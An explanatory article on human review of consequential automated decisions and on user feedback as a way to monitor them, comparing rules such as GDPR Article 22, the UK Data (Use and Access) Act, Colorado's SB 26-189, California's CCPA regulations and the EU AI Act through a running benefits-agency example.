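# Human review of consequential AI decisions and user feedback as a monitor of deployed systems

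## What are human review and user feedback meant to do?

In human review, a person who can change the result examines an AI system's output about a particular case. User feedback is what people who operate or converse with an AI tool reveal, through what they say or how they behave, about how well it worked. Lawmakers and companies rely on both as safeguards once a system is in use. A reviewer can stop a wrong decision about one person, while feedback can alert the organisation behind the system to a fault that affects many people.

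The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) how automated systems already help decide who receives social benefits, who gets a job, who can borrow money and what diagnosis a patient receives. Some of these systems use machine learning and others follow rules that programmers wrote, and the EDPS counts both as automated decision-making.

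The running example is an imaginary benefits agency that receives 10,000 applications a month. An AI system, bought from a software company, reads each application and recommends approval or refusal, and a caseworker sees the recommendation on a screen. Suppose 500 of the month's recommendations are wrong, some because they would refuse people who qualify and others because they would approve people who do not. Nobody at the agency knows which 500. If the caseworkers correct 300 of them, their *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, is 60 per cent. If they also make 100 *false overrides*, replacing correct recommendations with wrong ones, the agency ends the month with 300 wrong decisions, compared with 500 if it had used the system alone.

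### The decision and the people around it

A *consequential decision* is one that materially affects a person's access to work, credit, housing, education, health care, benefits or liberty. Laws differ on which decisions count. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), Colorado's governor signed a new statute on automated decisions in May 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, lists education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits, but not bail or sentencing, where some American judges consult risk scores.

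The software company in the example is the *provider*, which Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed for it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The agency is the *deployer*, which the same article defines as a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. An agency that wrote its own software would be both.

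The caseworker is the *user*, the person who operates the tool. The applicant is the *affected person*, who may never see the tool or know that it exists. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) uses the term "consumer" for affected people, including employees, job applicants and others whose eligibility a business evaluates. Sometimes one person fills both roles, as when someone asks a public chatbot about a rash and lives with the answer. In the benefits agency the roles belong to different people, which matters a good deal for feedback because the person who bears the loss isn't the one operating the tool.

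A *solely automated decision* is one in which no human plays a meaningful part. In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000) pointed out that almost no decision would qualify under a very strict reading of "solely", since people write the programs. He proposed instead that a decision is solely automated when a person "fails to actively exercise any real influence on the outcome". By this definition, a decision is solely automated if a caseworker presses "confirm" without looking at the file, even if her name is on the letter. The EDPS borrows the word "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which people formally decide but are influenced by a system's recommendations.

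One cause of that state is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EDPS gives several reasons for it. Operators credit the system with expertise, especially on complex or specialised data they feel unqualified to judge. They may also fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. Time pressure makes the tendency worse, because a person who already has a plausible answer is less likely to look for evidence against it.

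The EDPS cites the police force in Durham, England, as a classic case. From 2017 its officers used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. This suggests automation bias but doesn't establish it, because officers would also agree often with a tool that was usually right. Telling the two apart requires looking at what people did when the tool was wrong. Experimenters can create such cases by planting errors and measuring what share of them reviewers catch.

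### When a person steps in

Organisations place people at different points in the process, and the phrase "human in the loop" blurs them.

In the first arrangement, a caseworker reviews every case before the decision takes effect. The EDPS considers oversight at this stage potentially the most consequential, since the operator can still intervene before anyone suffers harm. It is also expensive, because reviewing 10,000 applications a month at ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, or eleven people working 150 hours each. At one minute each, the work would take slightly more than one person. An agency that bought the system to save staff time therefore has a reason to prefer the shorter check.

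The agency could instead let the system's decisions take effect and have a person review one only when the applicant asks. This costs far less and focuses attention on people who believe something went wrong. But by the time of the review, an applicant may have gone weeks without money. Review also reaches only those who know they can ask and have a reason to. An applicant whom the system approved by mistake is unlikely to ask, so errors of that kind go uncorrected.

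A person supervising the whole system, rather than reviewing single decisions, examines how it behaves across thousands of cases, such as whether refusals jumped after a software update or whether one group of applicants fares worse than another. One useful method is the *random audit*, in which experts check a random sample of outputs whether or not anyone complained. A supervisor with enough authority can have the system corrected or switched off, which careful review of a single case cannot achieve.

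Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, builds his argument on this difference. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a particular prediction, such as a judge's decision whether to follow a risk score. He surveyed 41 policy documents on such oversight, concluded that governments rely on it too heavily, and proposed "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify its use of the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human review works. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification. These checks happen before deployment, so agencies would still need monitoring to catch faults that appear later.

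Supervision can be as ineffective as a rushed file check. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and according to the EDPS, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

For either kind of work, *meaningful review* requires a reviewer with the competence, information, time and authority to reach a different result.

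### Why ask for a person at all?

The most familiar reason for human review is to reduce errors. Green describes the human's intended role as quality control, a guard against mistaken or biased predictions. People can also notice things that a fixed procedure doesn't account for. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare claim that involves undocumented hardship or a conflict between income records and the income the applicant declared. A caseworker can phone the applicant to ask about either.

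People also want human review so that someone is answerable for the decision. An official who decides can be asked for reasons, and a superior or a court can hold the official to them. The European Commission raised this concern when it defended an early version of the EU rule on automated decisions. In a passage that Bygrave quotes, it warned that a machine's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The Commission was describing automation bias without using the term, and it treated the problem as a failure of duty as well as a source of mistakes. Green objects that a human reviewer can also make accountability worse. If the agency and its supplier chose a bad system, a rule that gives a caseworker the final approval lets them "foist accountability for algorithmic harms onto lower-level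 human operators".

The remaining reason is respect for the person judged. When the Commission proposed the rule in 1990, it said it wanted to protect people's interest in participating in decisions that matter to them. An institution that decided from a person's "data shadow" alone would deprive that person of any chance to influence the outcome. Bygrave goes further and argues that, at least in some circumstances, being judged by a machine insults a person's dignity and so counts as a significant effect in itself. On this view, an applicant can have a legitimate complaint even when the refusal was correct.

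Evidence on accuracy tests only the first of these reasons. Suppose the agency's supplier improves the system until it makes 10 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. The caseworkers, who tire and get distracted, catch five of the 10 but introduce 40 false overrides, which raises the total to 45 errors. Anyone who wanted reviewers only for accuracy should now want to remove them. Someone who wanted an official to answer for each refusal, or wanted applicants to have a hearing, now knows that review added 35 errors but has no reason yet to stop wanting those things. Conversely, a catch rate of 90 per cent would be an excellent result on errors, but it would not show whether anybody had listened to an applicant.

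The other two reasons still need evidence, but of a different kind. One could check whether anyone can name the official who answered for a wrongful refusal, or whether applicants reached a person with the power to change the result. Green complains that policymakers who invoke rights and dignity rarely cite evidence that human oversight advances them, and the complaint seems fair. A caseworker who confirms recommendations without reading them neither improves accuracy nor gives the applicant a hearing.

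### What feedback can do that review cannot

Suppose that after an update the agency's system starts to misread payslips from people with weekly wages, treating a week's pay as a day's. A careful caseworker who sees one of these files will notice the absurd income figure and correct the refusal, which protects that applicant. Unless she tells somebody, the system will go on making the same mistake in other caseworkers' files, some of which will get a less careful reading. If she and several colleagues report the problem, the agency can see that the refusals share a cause and the provider can repair it. Feedback of this kind usually comes after some harm, since people lose money while the reports accumulate and until the repair is made.

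Human review and user feedback can inform each other. Each override is a small piece of evidence that the system erred, but an agency can use it only if it records the override and the reason for it, not just the final decision, and someone reads the records.

*Explicit feedback* is a rating, comment or report that a user gives deliberately: a thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer, or a message to the help desk. It may include an explanation, which makes it valuable to engineers, but giving it takes the user time and usually brings little in return. The *feedback rate* is the share of all interactions that receive explicit feedback, while the *report rate* is the share of actual failures that someone reports. The two rates can differ. If users comment on 1 per cent of interactions, they might report a higher share of failures because they speak up mainly when something goes wrong, or a lower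 share because they mostly send praise. Calculating the report rate requires a count of failures that doesn't depend on user reports.

Users also give feedback indirectly through their behaviour, such as when they rephrase a question, abandon a request halfway, or delete a tool's draft and start again. A provider can collect these signs without asking users anything, but has to guess what they mean. Someone who rephrases a question may have received a bad answer or thought of a better question, and someone who leaves the conversation may be fed up or may have found what they needed.

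Both sources depend on the user noticing errors. If a tool gives a wrong answer that looks right, the user accepts it. This is an *invisible failure*, one after which the user gives no visible sign of a problem. Automation bias makes invisible failures more likely, so it weakens feedback as well as review. A caseworker who trusts the system too much will neither correct the payslip error nor report it. The applicant has a much stronger motive to notice the error, but has no feedback button and must complain or appeal.

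### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

Legislators wanted humans involved in such decisions long before modern AI. The French parliament adopted the final text of its data protection law in December 1977, and the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) contains that text. Article 2 covers decisions that involve assessing human behaviour. Courts may not base these decisions on an automated profile of the person at all, while administrative bodies and private organisations may use a profile, but not as the only basis. Article 3 gives people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The law is dated 6 January 1978, according to the first annual report of CNIL (1980), the data protection commission it created.

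Few countries copied the idea until the European Union (1995) put it into Article 15 of its Data Protection Directive. Member states had to give everyone the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal effects on them, or significantly affected them, if it was based "solely on automated processing" of data meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The directive allowed exceptions, subject to conditions, for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. One safeguard it suggested for contracts was an arrangement that let people put their point of view.

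Article 15 differs from the French model more than it appears to. The French article forbids the decision, while Article 15 gives the individual a right. As Bygrave read it, a member state could comply by letting people object, so automated decisions might continue until somebody did. Even a successful objection obliged the organisation only to review critically the criteria behind the decision, not to change them.

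The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, replaced the directive. Its Article 22 keeps the core of the old rule, including the word "solely", and adds explicit consent as a third exception. It also goes beyond the wording of the directive's Article 15 by giving people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision when an organisation relies on a contract or consent. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a chapter by Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave, finds this protection stronger on its face than Article 15's, though it also raises doubts.

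Article 22's wording leaves two gaps in the benefits agency's case. First, a public body that automates its refusals would most likely rely on the remaining exception, for decisions authorised by law. Article 22 then requires "suitable measures" to protect the applicant, but it expressly grants a right to human intervention only in the contract and consent cases, so whether she can insist on it depends on the authorising law. Second, if a caseworker takes a real part in each decision, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply, however heavily the caseworker relies on the system's recommendation. Colorado's 2026 statute instead covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, which can include a tool that only advises.

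## Which AI decisions must a human review by law?

No major law requires a person to check every decision in which an AI system plays a part. Laws attach duties to certain decisions, and their scope depends on how they define those decisions. The GDPR, the British rules that replaced its Article 22 and California's privacy regulations attach their duties to solely automated decisions, while Colorado's statute uses the wider test of whether the system "materially influences" the decision.

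Other measures apply to particular types of system or decision. The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, and the EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) protects couriers, drivers and others who get work through an app. California's Senate Bill 1120 (2024) restricts software that health insurers use to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, while its Senate Bill 947 (2026) concerns employers that discipline or dismiss workers. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019) set rules for each government's own departments. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, require human review by contract, through usage policies that their customers accept.

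| Rule | Trigger | When a person steps in | What the reviewer must be able to do | Main exceptions and limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | On request, if the organisation relies on a contract or consent | No standard in the article | Contract, authorising law, explicit consent | Applies since May 2018 |
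| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | On request, after the decision | Play a "meaningful" part, which ministers may define further | Tighter limits for health and other sensitive data | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system, even one that only advises | During use; two people confirm each remote biometric match | Understand the system's limits, interpret and override outputs, stop the system | Some low-risk tools; some police and border uses of biometrics | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
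| EU Platform Work Directive | Platform's automated system takes or supports a decision about a worker | Before suspension or termination; on request for other serious decisions | Override the system, with training and protection from reprisals | Review right excludes some self-employed "business users" | Transposition deadline 2 December 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Business makes a significant decision without human involvement | On appeal, if the business offers appeals in place of an opt-out | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information, change the decision | Public bodies; some hiring and work-allocation tools | In force; compliance from 1 January 2027 |
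| California SB 947 | Employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | Before the employer acts on the output | Investigate independently and find corroboration | Employers that rely on the output less heavily | Sent to the governor in September 2026; start date in the bill 1 July 2027 |
| California SB 1120 | Health insurer uses software in judging medical necessity | Before a denial, delay or change of care | Hold a clinical licence and competence in the clinical issue | Decisions on other grounds | In force since 1 January 2025 |
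| Colorado SB 26-189 | Output materially influences a consequential decision | On request, after an adverse outcome | Weigh primary evidence, understand the output, override it | Summarising tools; much of health care; "commercially reasonable" limit | Decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Output is a principal basis for a high-impact federal decision | During use, and on appeal where appropriate | Oversee the system, with training suited to the use | Written waivers; national security systems | Minimum practices due since April 2026 |
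| Canada's directive | Federal system automates all or part of an administrative decision | Before the decision, at the two higher impact levels | Make the final decision | The two lower impact levels | In force since 2019 |
| OpenAI's usage policies | Customer automates a high-stakes decision in a sensitive area | No stage fixed | No general standard | Areas outside the policy's list | Version of October 2025 |
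| Anthropic's usage policy | Customer uses Claude for advice or decisions in a listed field | Before the result becomes final | Hold a professional qualification in the field | Uses between businesses | Version of September 2025 |

### How adding a person removes the duty

Human review has two roles in data protection law, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026) from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which works with London's councils. Review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and the law may also require an organisation to provide it. An organisation that involves a person at the start can therefore avoid the duty to provide one later.

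A benefits agency in an EU country that automates its refusals will usually need a law that authorises them and protects applicants. It doesn't need such a law if a caseworker has a real part in each refusal, but Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't define what counts as a real part. The EU's data protection authorities gave a partial definition in their 2018 guidelines, under which the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data.

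There is a reasonable case for this design, because an applicant whose file a competent caseworker has already judged has received much of what a right to human intervention would give her. But the agency makes the first assessment of whether its own review is good enough. If it classifies its refusals as human decisions, the applicant loses all the Article 22 safeguards. To claim them, she would have to show that the caseworker merely pressed "confirm", and the evidence for that is in the agency's records.

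California gives the most exact account of what the added person must do. CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the California Privacy Protection Agency, cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or "substantially" replaces, human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as human involvement, a reviewer must satisfy three conditions:

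- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A reviewer must meet all the conditions. A manager with full authority who doesn't understand the score fails the test, as does an analyst who understands it but cannot change the result.

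California's regulators had considered a wider rule. The CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered outputs that a person used as "a key factor" in a decision. Having someone weigh the score conscientiously would not have exempted a business, since the score would still have been a key factor. The final text dropped the "key factor" wording. When commenters asked the CPPA to clarify further, it replied that only technology used to make significant decisions "without human involvement" triggers the duties to give notice and to offer opt-outs and access. The law firm Manatt, in *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, observed that the change brought California closer to the GDPR's focus on full automation.

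These regulations don't apply to the benefits agency, because government entities are not "businesses" under them. They could apply to a private employer that screens 10,000 job applications a month. If its recruiter meets all three conditions for every applicant, the employer has none of the duties that attach to automated decisions. Otherwise, it must tell applicants about the technology before using it and explain its use to those who ask, according to *California's 2026 CCPA Regulations*, a guide on the legal news site JD Supra. It must also let people opt out unless an exception applies.

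Under one such exception, a business can refuse opt-outs if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. *CCPA's New Era*, a newsletter article by Andrew Clearwater, describes another exception for tools used solely for hiring or for allocating work, so long as they don't discriminate. A rejected job applicant might therefore receive a notice and an explanation but have no way to reach a person.

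The employer has an incentive to give each application only a token human review. Suppose it rejects 9,500 of its 10,000 applicants each month, 5 per cent of those rejected appeal, and each appeal takes half an hour. The appeals would take about 240 hours a month. Carefully reviewing every application, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,670 hours, so an honest employer might prefer to automate the decisions and hear appeals. Glancing at every application for one minute would take only 167 hours, and if that counted as human involvement, the rules would not apply to the employer at all. Whether it counts depends on the second condition, the duty to analyse the output and the other relevant information, which a recruiter is unlikely to meet in a minute.

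The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the regulations in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part of the regulations.

### Britain's move from prohibition to safeguards

According to *UK data reforms unpacked*, by the law firm Freshfields, Britain's own copy of Article 22 largely prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects. Parliament replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new Article 22A keeps the word "solely" and defines a solely automated decision as one in which "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics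 or behaviour.

The Act does not define "meaningful" any further. Under Part 5, *Data protection and privacy*, ministers may make regulations declaring that certain arrangements do, or do not, involve a person meaningfully. They could declare that a caseworker who approves recommendations in batches is not meaningfully involved. They could also accept a weak form of review, which would exempt organisations using it from the safeguards.

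The larger change is to the rules for decisions that remain solely automated. Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at TLT, writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Act replaces a general prohibition with a more permissive framework built on safeguards. An organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

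A British benefits agency could therefore let its system refuse a claim based on income alone, without a special statute authorising automation, as long as it provided those safeguards. A disability claim is harder to automate because the file contains medical evidence. The National Law Review, a legal news site, notes that the stricter rules still apply to "special category" data, the legal term for sensitive information such as health records. For such data, the agency would generally need either the applicant's explicit consent or both a basis in law and a substantial public interest.

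The reform also benefits refused applicants, because Britain's safeguards extend to solely automated decisions that a statute authorises. The GDPR's express right to human intervention does not cover those decisions.

Police and other law-enforcement bodies in Britain follow a parallel set of provisions in the amended Data Protection Act, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). They may withhold the usual safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. This duty does not depend on a request, since the suspect may not know that an automated decision was made.

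### Colorado's "materially influence" test

In Colorado, the caseworker's role does not determine whether the statute applies. To "materially influence" a decision under the statute, an AI output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and must affect the outcome. It can do so by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or by otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

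If the private employer's software ranks applicants and a recruiter interviews those at the top, the ranking materially influences who gets the job. The employer has the same duties whether the recruiter studies every application or never looks below the tenth name. In California, however, the state's rules on automated decisions would not apply to the employer if the recruiter studied every application.

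An employer could still dispute the second half of the test by claiming that the recruiter would have rejected the applicant anyway, so the software didn't affect the outcome. The statute's list weakens that argument by treating ranking and recommending as ways of affecting an outcome. The attorney general may also adopt rules with presumptions and examples, which could settle the point in advance.

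Colorado requires deployers to notify people before the decision that they use such technology. After an adverse outcome, such as a rejected job application or materially worse terms for a loan, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. It must also explain how to get further information. The person may then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human review and reconsider the decision.

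Someone who rents a flat, applies for insurance or takes out a loan in Colorado will therefore often be able to get a human review that the GDPR would not provide once a human had taken part in the decision. But the duty is fairly light, because a deployer need not involve anybody in the original decision and must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A firm could invoke that phrase to refuse reviews that cost more than the decision is worth to it, even if the decision matters greatly to the applicant. The attorney general must adopt rules clarifying these rights by 1 January 2027, the day the statute starts to apply.

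The trigger also has gaps. Colorado's statute excludes any tool that an individual uses only to prepare material, such as a summary or a translation, for human review in administrative processing. The benefits agency's supplier could therefore remove the recommendation from the caseworker's screen and provide a summary of each file instead. If the summary gives a weekly wage as a day's pay, or leaves out a letter about the applicant's rent, the caseworker may reach the same wrong refusal as before, with no recommendation to trigger the statute. The exclusion makes sense for a translation program, but it is harder to defend for a summary that the caseworker reads instead of the file.

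The law also does not treat fraud-prevention activities as consequential decisions, so an agency could argue that the rules do not cover an automated fraud flag that holds up a payment. Most organisations subject to the federal health privacy law HIPAA are exempt except as employers, although they have some disclosure duties when they use AI to assess eligibility for financial assistance. Insurers covered by Colorado's separate law on algorithms in insurance count as compliant with this law in their insurance business. Schools and universities can use their existing procedures for student records and appeals.

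It is unclear whether the statute covers a state benefits agency. The General Assembly included public benefits among the covered domains, but it defined a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", which does not naturally describe a government department. A private contractor that decides eligibility on the state's behalf fits the definition more easily.

Memorandum M-25-21, which applies to US federal agencies, classes an AI use as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. The classification can apply whether or not a person oversees the decision, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself exempt the use. If the benefits agency were federal, it would have to test the system before use, train its operators and provide oversight suited to the stakes. Applicants would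 get timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate".

Agencies had a year from April 2025 to put these practices in place. They must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply, unless their chief AI officer waives a requirement in writing. The federal test, "principal basis", is harder to meet than Colorado's "non-de minimis factor". An AI recommendation that a caseworker weighs equally with four other documents might meet Colorado's test but not the federal one.

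### Oversight without a review of every case

The EU's AI Act applies to the agency's system regardless of how much the caseworker contributes. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, most credit scoring, and public authorities' assessments of eligibility for essential benefits. Article 6 exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence the outcome. A system that profiles people is never exempt, and a system that assesses an applicant's finances to recommend a refusal would almost certainly be profiling them.

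The Act divides oversight between provider and deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They should be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, decide to disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

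None of this creates a general duty to review each decision. Subject to the GDPR and national law, the agency could comply by having three trained supervisors watch the system's refusals for anomalies, with the power to reverse any refusal or suspend the software. An applicant could not use Article 14 to demand that one of them read her file. This arrangement might catch the payslip fault after an update faster than hurried file checks would, but it offers much less protection against a mistake in a single unusual application.

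The Act does require case-by-case checking for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a street camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Suppose each checker would wrongly confirm one false match in five. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm only one in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the second checker defers to the first, the rate stays at one in five. Two diligent people can also make the same mistake because the faces look alike, so in practice the rate will lie between these figures.

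EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. The benefits agency doesn't need the two-person check if it uses a face scan only to verify that an applicant is who she claims to be, because the Act distinguishes such verification from remote identification.

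Organisations originally had to meet most of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already on the market comply. Until the new dates, an applicant in the EU must rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR and on national administrative law.

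### Decisions that a person must make

Some rules go further and reserve the decision itself for a human. The Platform Work Directive requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any decision that causes equivalent harm. A food-delivery company therefore cannot let its software block a courier and offer a human appeal only afterwards.

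The directive also covers decisions that an automated system only supports. A worker can ask a contact person to explain such a decision, and can request a review of serious ones, such as a refusal to pay for completed work. The platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. Its overseers need the training and authority to override the system, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so. That protection is unusual among the rules compared here, although the EDPS gives fear of the consequences as one reason reviewers defer to automated systems. EU governments had to adopt national rules by 2 December 2026, and these will supply the practical detail. The directive would not help a benefits applicant, but it would apply to a private delivery platform even if a manager approved each suspension.

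California's SB 947 would prohibit employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers, according to the law firm CDF in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Further duties would apply if an employer relies on the system "primarily". A committee analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 947*, written before the final vote, described a human reviewer who must investigate independently and gather supporting evidence, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's own work, peer reviews and witness interviews. The employer may not use the system's output against the worker if the employer cannot corroborate it or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

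Finding corroboration for a recommendation is more demanding than reading it and agreeing. Suppose a warehouse's software flags a packer as unproductive because his scanner has been losing its connection. A reviewer who looks only at the software's figures will see a slow worker, but one who has to find corroboration may check the packed boxes or talk to the packer's supervisor and discover the fault.

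The value of the review depends heavily on how independent the evidence is. Under the analysis, witness interviews could include relevant online customer reviews, but a platform's software may have used the same reviews to calculate the worker's score, in which case the reviewer would be checking the score against its own source. The word "primarily" is also open to dispute, because an employer can claim that the score was only one of several factors.

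The Legislature approved the bill and sent it to the governor by early September 2026. The governor had vetoed a predecessor, SB 7, in October 2025. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the new bill, said it would be the first law of its kind in the United States if enacted. The bill's provisions would take effect on 1 July 2027, according to the workplace news site Allwork.Space.

California's SB 1120 sets a stricter rule for health insurance. An insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that determination. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law also bars insurers from using tools that base their determinations solely on group data.

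An equivalent rule for the benefits agency would let software collect an applicant's medical evidence but require a doctor to make any refusal on medical grounds. As with the other rules in this group, the agency couldn't comply by assigning just anyone to the decision. Software could still make refusals that don't depend on medical necessity, such as an insurer's rejection of a claim because of an unpaid premium.

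Canada's directive requires more human involvement in decisions with more serious effects. A federal department that automates all or part of an administrative decision must first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. The levels range from minor, brief effects at level I to very serious, irreversible effects at level IV. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, the department must build specific points of human intervention into the process, and a person must make the final decision.

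If the benefits agency were a Canadian federal department, it might automate a small adjustment to a monthly payment, as a level II decision, but need a caseworker to decide whether to withdraw someone's only income, as a level III decision. This avoids spending expensive review time on trivial matters. However, the level depends on the questionnaire, which the department fills in about its own system. An official who understates how hard a wrongful refusal is to reverse may remove the caseworker from the process.

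AI developers' policies bind deployers through contracts. In its usage policies of October 2025, OpenAI prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas such as employment, credit, housing, insurance and essential government services. A British benefits agency that built its system on an OpenAI model would therefore need human review even for refusals that British law allows it to automate.

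Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review content or decisions in fields such as law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing before they become final. The requirement covers output that consumers receive, not dealings between businesses, and public benefits are not among the listed fields. A private landlord who used Claude to assess prospective tenants would need such a professional. However, an applicant the landlord turned down has no contract with Anthropic and would usually have to rely on the company to enforce the policy, and the company might never learn of the breach.

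### What the rules expect of the reviewer

The most common requirement is that someone in the process has the authority to depart from the system's output. California, Colorado, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive all require this. A caseworker who can approve refusals alone but needs a manager's permission for each override might not meet the requirement under any of them.

The rules differ more on what the reviewer must know and consider. California's privacy regulations require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output and to analyse other relevant information. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is more detailed. The reviewer must have training, consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and "not default to the system output". She must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data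 used to produce it and the principal factors behind it.

The demand for primary evidence would change what a caseworker at the benefits agency reviews. The recommendation and the explanation for it both come from the same software. If the system misread a payslip, its explanation may correctly cite the applicant's recorded income as disqualifying, and the recommendation will look sound. To see the error, the caseworker would have to open the payslip itself, which is the primary evidence.

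Reviewers depend on the supplier for some of the information they need. Colorado's statute requires developers to describe the technology's known limitations to deployers, give them instructions for human review, and notify them of updates likely to affect its performance. Deployers' disclosures to consumers about the technology and its data depend partly on what the developer has supplied, and developers can withhold trade secrets. If the benefits agency's supplier tells it little about a system, caseworkers may have full formal authority to override a score but no good way of knowing when they should.

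Legislators have addressed the time needed for review least. The AI Act mentions "necessary support" and the Platform Work Directive requires sufficient staff for oversight, but neither sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. Colorado's statute and California's privacy regulations do not set them either. A fixed number would be crude, since a simple application may take two minutes and a difficult one two hours. Without a limit, however, an agency can give trained caseworkers full authority and still assign each of them 500 files a day.

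## How do courts and regulators tell real review from a formality?

Even a trained caseworker with full authority has just under a minute per file if she handles 500 in an eight-hour day. To find out whether she is really reviewing them, an enforcer needs records of how long she spent on each file, how often she departed from the recommendation, what she could see and what she wrote down.

Regulators have only recently begun to explain how they would assess such records. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), invited comments on draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The AP drew on EU guidelines, research, some court decisions and its staff's experience, and quoted a complaint that the scarcity of precedents made the task harder. It published the final guidance that July. According to *Netherlands*, a summary by the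 technology regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, reviewers should consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

The EDPS has since written a checklist for EU institutions. The proposed measures include error-detection rates, override frequency, reaction times and checks of sample cases, according to *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper.

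### What the records can prove

Time per case is easy to collect if the software logs when someone opens and closes a file. A very short time is strong evidence of a formality, since nobody can read a payslip, a tenancy agreement and a doctor's letter in five seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence of real review, because the file may have stayed open while the caseworker answered the phone. Averages can also mislead, since ten files averaging five minutes each could be nine at ten seconds and one at more than 48 minutes. An enforcer would learn more by checking whether complicated files take longer than simple ones.

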